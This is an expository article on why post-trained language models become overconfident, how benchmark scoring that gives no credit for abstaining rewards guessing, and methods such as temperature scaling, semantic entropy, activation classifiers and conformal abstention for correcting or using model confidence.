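Training a model against a program that checks answers can still cause sharpening, even though the program doesn't reward confident wording. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it was highly confident even when it was wrong. The variance of its confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001, which makes it hard to separate right answers from wrong ones with a confidence threshold.

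*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers with cross-entropy loss. Both methods improved accuracy. GRPO improved it more but left the model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of data.

To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question from the starting model and measured the probability of the token that stated the final decision. Reinforcement learning can only favour answers that the model already produces. If nearly all of them end with a decision token above 0.99, selecting among them will not produce well-calibrated probabilities. High probabilities are expected here because once the written reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final token only has to repeat it. The token's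 probability then measures how well the decision follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with different methods, and supervised fine-tuning also did better there. It gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse. The comparison may have put DPO at an unusual disadvantage, because the rejected response in each pair was an empty text for the trivia and mathematics questions. On those questions, DPO trained the model to prefer the reference answer to no answer, rather than to a plausible wrong one.

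*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that rewarding correctness alone substantially worsened calibration even on kinds of task the model wasn't trained on. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and needs its own training.

Post-trained models can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when these models wrote out their reasoning, they were overconfident on competition-level mathematics but, like base models, underconfident on school-level problems.

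In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also improve discrimination at one point in an answer and harm it at another. They trained three models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), one wrote its own text and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on it (distillation), and one learned by reinforcement learning from checkable answers. They measured confidence by how strongly each model concentrated its probability on a few next tokens.

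The starting model's confidence before it began reasoning weakly predicted whether it would solve a problem, with an average AUROC of 0.594 over four tests. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 0.320. An AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on the problems the model went on to fail than on those it solved.

The ranking reversed after the reasoning. For each problem, Li and colleagues sampled many solutions and took two majority votes, one among all the solutions and one among the 10% with the highest confidence.

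| Training | Majority of all solutions | Majority of the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 46.2 percent correct | 46.4 percent correct |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 percent correct | 54.4 percent correct |
| Distillation | 58.5 percent correct | 53.5 percent correct |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4 percent correct | 62.8 percent correct |

Only the model trained by reinforcement learning gained much from the filter, so its confidence in finished solutions helped identify which were right. This doesn't mean that the model was calibrated, because the confidence measure isn't a probability of being correct. A developer would first have to convert it to a probability using questions with known answers.

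### One model at every stage of post-training

Most comparisons of a base model with an assistant combine the effects of several training stages. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, released a version after each stage, so Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, could test each version on 22,267 factual questions. They counted the errors each version made with at least 95 percent confidence. The last two columns of the table are derived from their counts.

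| Stage | Confident errors | Questions answered with at least 95 percent confidence | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 7 percent | 4 percent |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 14 percent | 8 percent |
| After DPO | 621 | 24 percent | 12 percent |
| After reinforcement learning from checkable answers | 852 | 28 percent | 13 percent |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, because there were about four times as many confident answers and each was about three times as likely to be wrong. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning. That stage uses cross-entropy loss, which favours calibration on text like the example answers, but those answers may be quite unlike the trivia questions in the test.

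Huang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so 95 percent confidence in a three-token answer means that the whole answer had a probability of only about 86 percent. A calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14 percent of such answers. The rise from 4 to 13 percent shows that high confidence became a less reliable sign of a correct answer, but an error rate of 13 percent doesn't by itself prove overconfidence.

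Calibration also worsened in five other comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. Expected calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. The paper's tables are inconsistent, giving between 23 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama base model, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

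Repeated sampling also became less useful for detecting errors after post-training. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to questions that the post-trained models had got wrong with high confidence, 68 percent of the errors recurred. A measure based on disagreement among samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones.

The chat format accounts for a large part of the increase. Huang and colleagues tested post-trained models both in their usual chat format and with the plain prompts that they gave to base models:

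| Model | Confident errors, base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the changed weights are responsible for most of the overconfidence, but by their own counts, only about half of Mistral's increase, a third of Qwen's and a seventh of Llama's remain with plain prompts. This supports the earlier suspicion that the chat format itself causes at least part of the rise in confidence. Post-training still has an effect, because every post-trained model made several times as many confident errors as its base model when given the same prompts.

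DPO may also push confidence up because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. No finite gap minimises the loss on a pair. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained a Mistral model on the same pairs, the share of questions with confident errors rose from 7.3 to 10.8 percent after eight passes, then fell to 9.6 percent after ten.

Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA and Qwen-VL, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. If accuracy rises as much as confidence, the gap between them need not grow. But the comparison concerned fine-tuning in general, so it is only weak evidence of how rewarding correct answers affects calibration.

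### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can usually measure only the finished models. One common test is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level academic questions on which a model must state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam lists root-mean-square calibration error, which is calculated by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in expected calibration error. Every model tested at the exam's launch was poorly calibrated.

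Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, answered 40.4 percent of the original questions correctly, with a calibration error of 56 percentage points. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it stated 96 percent confidence on every question.

Some of that error came from the exam, because justified confidence looks like overconfidence when a correct answer is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the exam's questions and answers and revised the faulty ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy then rose to 48.2 percent, and its calibration error fell to 49 points. On the revised questions alone, its accuracy rose from 19.0 to 48.9 percent and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points.

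Even the corrected error is very large, but the model is probably less overconfident in ordinary use, because the exam's organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. This has much the same effect as the selection of questions for SimpleQA. We also can't tell from this result how much of the overconfidence came from reinforcement learning, because Google hasn't published the corresponding figures for the base model.

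## How test scoring rewards guessing

The main score on *Humanity's Last Exam* is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model that replies "I don't know" gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests work this way, and that this helps explain why models still hallucinate after post-training.

### Why a guess beats abstaining

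Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Let $R$ be the finite set of responses a model could give, and let $p_r$ be the probability, by the model's own beliefs, that the grader will accept response $r$. The model may not know which response is correct, but at least one is, so

$$\sum_{r\in R} p_r \ge 1$$

The probabilities $p_r$ sum to at least 1, and to more than 1 if the grader might accept more than one response, so the largest $p_r$ must be at least $1/|R|$, which is above zero. Giving response $r$ has an expected score of $p_r$, while abstaining scores 0. So whatever the model believes, some answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

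A model that guesses the birthdays of 10,000 strangers would score about 27 points on average, while one that always declines to answer would score none. Kalai and colleagues add in their preprint that the proof covers models with search, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

Even a well-calibrated model scores higher when it guesses. Model A from the earlier example is calibrated, with confidence 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.55 on the other half. It scores 75 percent if it answers everything and only 47.5 percent if it declines the 0.55 half.

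### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine give no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which test knowledge and reasoning, mostly with multiple-choice questions
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which test mathematics
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format
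- SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems
- *Humanity's Last Exam*

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with issues such as hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even more.

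The survey covers only the tests that a few leaderboards displayed in June 2025. HELM, the collection behind one of them, contains hundreds of other tests, and some do give credit for abstaining. One includes a question about who probably planted a bomb, given that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Some of the nine surveyed tests have little to do with factual hallucination. For example, a model has little to be unsure about when the task is to write 300 words without a comma.

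Adding separate tests for hallucination may not be enough if developers keep these benchmarks. The preprint explains why by comparing hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test can be enough to stop that habit, because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests. But declining to answer lowers a model's score on every test that counts only correct answers.

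### The penalty that matches a threshold

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-L$. For a model whose best answer has probability $q$ of being correct, the expected score from answering is

$$q - L(1-q)$$

This is above zero exactly when $q > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, we set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

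$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A test can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores $q$ on average, so it beats abstaining only when $q > t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the original scheme's scores of 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, so the two schemes always rank models in the same order.

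The penalty rises steeply with the threshold, from 1 point at 50 percent to 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. The preprint lists 2 points for 75 percent, but the formula and the *Nature* paper both give 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67 percent confidence.

Several large exams for people penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Their instructions state the penalty, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth making.

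A penalty for wrong answers can also distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Model B from the earlier example has a confidence of 0.75 on every question, so its accuracy is the same as model A's. The table shows each model's average score when it answers only if answering raises its expected score.

| Penalty | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
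| 3 | 75 percent | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 percent | 0.25 | 0 |

### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model lacks the information to determine how confident it should be before answering.

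Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. A prompt might explain that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess. They want to add such instructions to existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, so that the scores developers already advertise no longer reward guessing.

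Open rubrics test behavioural calibration, which means answering only when the chance of being correct is above the stated threshold. (The preprint's definition accidentally reverses this and has the model decline when its chance is above the threshold.) A model can also meet a high threshold by giving a less specific answer. It might be 90 percent sure that someone's birthday is in autumn without being sure of any date, but a test that accepts only the exact date would give it no credit for answering "autumn".

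Testing at many thresholds measures much the same thing as the Brier score. Suppose a model has confidence $q$ in its best answer, and $y$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If we draw $t$ evenly between 0 and 1 and the model follows the rule, its average score with a reward for abstaining is

$$\int_0^q y\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \frac{1 + y - (q-y)^2}{2}$$

Averaged over questions, this equals (1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2, where accuracy is the share of the model's best guesses that are correct. An examiner can therefore assess a model's confidence from whether it answers or declines, without asking for a percentage.

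### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for the consistency check described earlier. In that check, four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and declined to answer when the two answers disagreed.

The researchers ran the experiment both with ordinary questions and with open rubrics. The table shows average scores without and with the check. The first two columns of scores are for the same model answers, graded with different penalties.

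| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

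All four models score worse with the check when graded on accuracy alone. Adding a penalty of 1 reverses this result for all four, even when the question doesn't mention the penalty.

Stating the penalty also helps by changing the models' behavior. When the prompt explained the scoring, Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and the check then added only 0.04 instead of 0.19. Telling Grok 4 the penalty for an error could therefore achieve much of what the check did.

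Kalai and colleagues conclude that with open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero. But in that last case the prompt told the models never to abstain, so when a model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 at zero penalty come from having a second attempt, so they are not evidence about abstention.

They also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores and would have scored higher by declining every question. A model with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers has a negative score when $c < Lw$, which means the fraction of its answers that are correct is below $t$. So fewer than 90 percent of each model's answers were correct when the prompt set the confidence threshold at 90 percent, and fewer than 75 percent were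 correct when it set the threshold at 75 percent.

### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

The same researchers compared two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers almost everything, while GPT-5-mini often declines.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6 percent | 76.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0 percent | 20.8 percent | 63.2 percent |
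| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 percent | 79.3 percent | 0.4 percent |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 percent | 76.7 percent | 1.5 percent |

On ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When the prompt asks both models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on ordinary questions came from guessing less often rather than a lack of knowledge.

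GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43 percent of the ordinary questions it answered without being told to guess. Telling it to guess raised the share of questions it got right by 5.8 percentage points and the share it got wrong by 55.9 points, so only about 9 percent of the extra answers were right.

OpenAI's summary of the research, also by Kalai and colleagues, gives somewhat different figures, taken from an earlier run. The newer model answered 22 percent of questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, while o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. In both runs, o4-mini was correct more often.

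### Current results with a penalty for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises errors. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

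The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partially correct} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including any it left unanswered. Because it excludes correct answers, the rate can be much higher than the share of all questions the model got wrong.

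Version 1.1 dates from October 2026. Before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were added to its leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The figures marked "about" are derived from the published ones.

| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 percent | about 5 percent | 11 percent | 54 |
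| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 percent | about 22 percent | about 70 percent | 46 |

Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. If their answers stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would score higher with a penalty below about 0.5 per wrong answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher with any larger penalty. A penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about one third, so only users willing to accept answers with as little as a one-in-three chance of being right should prefer Fable 5.1 on these questions.

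Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest OpenAI models. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. If Astra answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, as Fable 5.1 did, a hallucination rate of 59 percent would mean it got about 19 percent of all questions wrong.

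Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the version 1.1 leaderboard, at 4 percent. But a model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the leaderboard for the original questions, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

On those original questions, the best main score rose from 4.8 in November 2025, when only three models were above zero, to 44 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But higher scores don't always come from better judgement about when to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 against 65.4 percent) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 against 63.6 percent). These figures imply that Fable 5.1's shares of correct and wrong answers were each about 1.8 percentage points higher. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the two increases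 cancel out, and the models' main scores were level.

Errors now also count towards a headline ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives version 1.1 a weight of 15 percent in its overall index of model capability, with 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding hallucinations. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the hallucination rate can cause a correct answer to lower the combined score. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, its hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by wrong and declined answers together) rises from 22/32 to 22/31. Assuming that the 5 percent component is 1 minus this rate, the combined score falls slightly despite the extra correct answer. The main score, correct minus wrong, doesn't have this flaw.

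### Whether scoring causes the guessing

The proof shows which behaviour scores best, but not that developers train models to behave that way. Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In the *Nature* paper, they claim that developers use test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods, and so end up with models that guess.

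However, developers who faced the same benchmarks made different choices. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, Anthropic's models led mainly because of low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mostly to accuracy. Leaderboards may encourage guessing, but developers can still build cautious models.

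Training can encourage guessing more directly. The standard reward for checkable answers is also 1 or 0, so the proof applies to the reward itself. The formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning suggests how strong the effect is. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, relative to "I don't know", by $e^6$, or about 400. For each guess at a stranger's birthday, the factor is only about 1.03, so a model that declined half of such questions before training would still decline about 49 percent of them.

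By this calculation, the reward mostly discourages the model from abstaining when it has a fair chance of being right. Guesses on hopeless questions would become much more common only if $\beta$ were very small or if the model couldn't distinguish those questions from easier ones. The second condition is plausible, because a model that is never rewarded for declining may learn to answer every question. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because base models guess before they receive any reward, and in the Tülu 3 models confident errors had already quadrupled after supervised fine-tuning.

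Users may also want confident answers. The reward model described earlier, which scored hedged wording far below plain statements, came from a method that learns from people's choices between responses. If customers choose similarly, a developer has a commercial reason to discourage "I don't know" whatever the benchmarks reward. But people comparing two answers often can't tell which is false, so their choices may not reflect what they would want if they knew.

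A more practical difficulty is that users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions are closer to real use than open rubrics. GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of ordinary questions and almost none when told to guess, so its behaviour under one prompt does not reliably predict its behaviour under another. A model could score well on every open rubric and still guess freely when nobody mentions a penalty. Companies that deploy models could partly solve this by putting a threshold in the system message, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. They would then have to decide how harmful an error is to their users, a judgement that test designers can avoid by using open rubrics.

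## Correcting a trained model's confidence without changing its answers

A confidence threshold in a system message helps only if the model's confidence is accurate, and post-training usually leaves it too high. Developers can correct it without retraining the model. To do this, they need to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, using questions with known answers.

### Temperature scaling

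Before a model gives probabilities to its options, it computes a score for each one, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_i$ by the same positive number $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The formula is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so it also works when only the probabilities are available.

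Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out questions, which the model didn't see in training. If the model gave 99 percent to many wrong options, its loss is high and a larger $T$ reduces it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. They also warn that if the model gets every held-out question right, which can happen when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and minimizing it makes the model completely certain. Requiring $T$ to be at least 1 prevents this.

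Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, cut the expected calibration error of the overconfident 110-layer image classifier described earlier from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. A more flexible correction, with a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised the error to 25.5 percent because it had too many parameters for the held-out set.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits for a question by the same positive number. This doesn't change their order, so the model's top answer stays the same and a wrong answer can't be corrected. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits always preserves the top answer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested temperature scaling on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered Gemma-31B's calibration error and Brier score but hardly changed its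 AUROC.

When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions the model is more confident about. Suppose the model gives 60 and 40 percent to the two options of one question. On another, it gives 62 percent to one option and 1 percent to each of 38 others. At $T=2$, its top confidences become 55 and 17 percent, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore improve or worsen how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

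### Reporting a probability and sampling from it

In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a calibrated model gave its three answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raised the first to 97.5 percent. Fitting a temperature to many such questions gives $T \approx 4.2$ and probabilities of about 62, 26 and 12 percent. These don't exactly match the original probabilities because training multiplied each one by a factor that depends on the reward, and temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities to the same power, can't fully undo that.

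The correction improves calibration, but the model again gives its second- and third-ranked answers when it samples from the corrected probabilities. About 54 percent of the sampled answers are wrong, compared with 41 percent before the correction.

The developer can avoid this by using the corrected probabilities only to report confidence. With beliefs of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that always gives its top answer and reports 60 percent confidence is wrong only 40 percent of the time, and its reported confidence is accurate. More generally, if the probabilities $p_i$ are accurate, a sampled answer is right with probability

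$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i \sum_i p_i = \max_i p_i$$

so sampling is never more accurate than giving the top answer.

Restoring confidence calibration therefore needn't add any mistakes, as long as the correction changes the reported confidence but not the answer. Generative calibration, however, can only be restored by changing what the model says.

### One temperature for many subjects

A single temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence on every subject, including those where its confidence was already accurate or too low. Yan and Guo (2026) measured the effect in *Chinese Decision* on small models that choose among listed options. They fitted each temperature on 1,993 held-out decisions and tested it on a benchmark of about 308,000. The table shows the expected calibration error of the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

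| Subject | Before correction | With $T = 1.108$ |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions together | 1.07 percent | 0.28 percent |
| General | 3.03 percent | 1.69 percent |
| Law | 5.70 percent | 4.03 percent |
| Medicine | 0.17 percent | 1.13 percent |
| Finance | 1.50 percent | 3.06 percent |

The overall calibration error is now lower than the calibration error in any one subject. The model is still overconfident on general questions but has become underconfident in medicine and finance, and these errors partly cancel when all the answers are binned together. The 2-billion-parameter model's calibration improved in every subject. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each subject when the system can tell which subject a question belongs to.

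The calibration of large assistants can vary much more between subjects. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, GPT-5.4's calibration error was 0.483 before solving, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, so writing out the reasoning made its confidence less accurate and less informative. Calibration errors on trivia were lower, which suggests that a temperature fitted on trivia would leave much of the overconfidence on logic uncorrected.

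The best temperature also varies greatly between models and measures of confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found one of 47.9 for a model's stated confidence on medical exam questions after training with correctness rewards. This squeezed stated confidences of 50 to 100 percent into 50 to 62 percent but kept their order, so the correction couldn't help the model choose which questions to decline.

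Yan and Guo's results also show that the best-calibrated model isn't always the best at deciding when to decline. After correction, their 4-billion-parameter model had an overall calibration error of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.28 percent for the smallest model, but its confidence scores better separated correct answers from wrong ones. When it declined the fifth of questions on which it was least confident, its accuracy rose from 86.0 percent on all questions to 94.7 percent on the remaining questions.

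### Agreement between sampled answers

For free-form answers, a developer can measure confidence by how far repeated answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the following procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
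3. Estimate the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$ and compute the semantic entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$.

If all ten answers mean "Paris", the semantic entropy is 0. If seven mean "Paris" and three mean "Rome", it is about 0.61, and if the answers are ten different birthdays, it is about 2.3. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Converting semantic entropy into a probability of being correct requires questions with known answers. The share of answers in the largest group, which Nakkiran and colleagues use, is already on a probability scale.

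Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of question sets and open models from 2023. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treats each wording as a different answer and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Semantic entropy can fail when it groups answers by meaning. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the response as a guess.

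Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that for 39 to 99 percent of hallucinated responses, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so the entropy was zero. Token probabilities still helped on six of the seven datasets, but many repeated errors looked confident by that measure too. The problem is especially severe for common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

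The sampling temperature matters as well. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature for the tokens and then measured agreement among ten samples. They scored calibration and discrimination separately:

- On questions from Google searches, the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B's largest-group share was 0.356 at temperature 1, 0.158 at temperature 0.5 and 0.057 at the fitted temperature.
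- On questions about a supplied passage, calibration was already good and the main gain was in discrimination. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's semantic entropy rose from 0.57 at temperature 1 to 0.78.

Two corrections that were more complex, including one that sets a different temperature for each token, did worse overall. Lamb and colleagues suggest that such methods can fit filler words instead of the words that give the answer.

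A token temperature never changes which next token is most likely, but it can change which meaning is most common among the sampled answers. Lamb and colleagues took the final answer from the most confident group, so their correction could change that answer. A developer can avoid this by generating each answer at the usual settings and using the extra samples only to estimate confidence. This still requires generating about ten extra answers to every question.

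### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A cheaper method reads confidence from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. The developer has the model answer questions with known answers, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and marks each answer right or wrong. A small classifier then learns to predict the mark. The simplest kind is logistic regression:

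$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers and $q$ is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The language model stays unchanged, unlike when developers fine-tune it to predict its own accuracy. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used 1,800 questions per dataset, 60 percent of them for training.

Classifiers trained on a model's activations can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained such classifiers on an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.76 using activations from before the model began to reason. Classifiers that combined activations from many tokens through learned attention weights were persistently overconfident, while others that used the covariance of the activations discriminated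 equally well and were much better calibrated.

Studies disagree on whether classifiers detect errors better than semantic entropy does. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, an activation classifier had an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports 0.77 to 0.92 for its classifiers and 0.58 for semantic entropy. The kind of error being tested probably explains much of the disagreement. Semantic entropy can detect arbitrary guesses because they vary across repeated samples, but a misconception produces the same wrong answer each time. Only a classifier trained on labelled examples has a chance of recognising it.

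Because these methods depend on examples, they can work less well when the subject changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a classifier trained on trivia transferred to other datasets better than the alternatives did, except to school mathematics. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found reasonable transfer between datasets in the same field, but no consistent transfer between fields such as factual knowledge and mathematics.

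### Conformal abstention

None of these corrections guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal abstention provides one by choosing the threshold for answering from marked examples. Suppose we have $n$ calibration questions, with a confidence $q_i$ and a mark for each answer. To keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$, we choose the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of wrong answers with } q_i > t}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha$$

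For a new question, the probability that the model answers and is wrong is then at most $\alpha$. With 999 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers on those questions.

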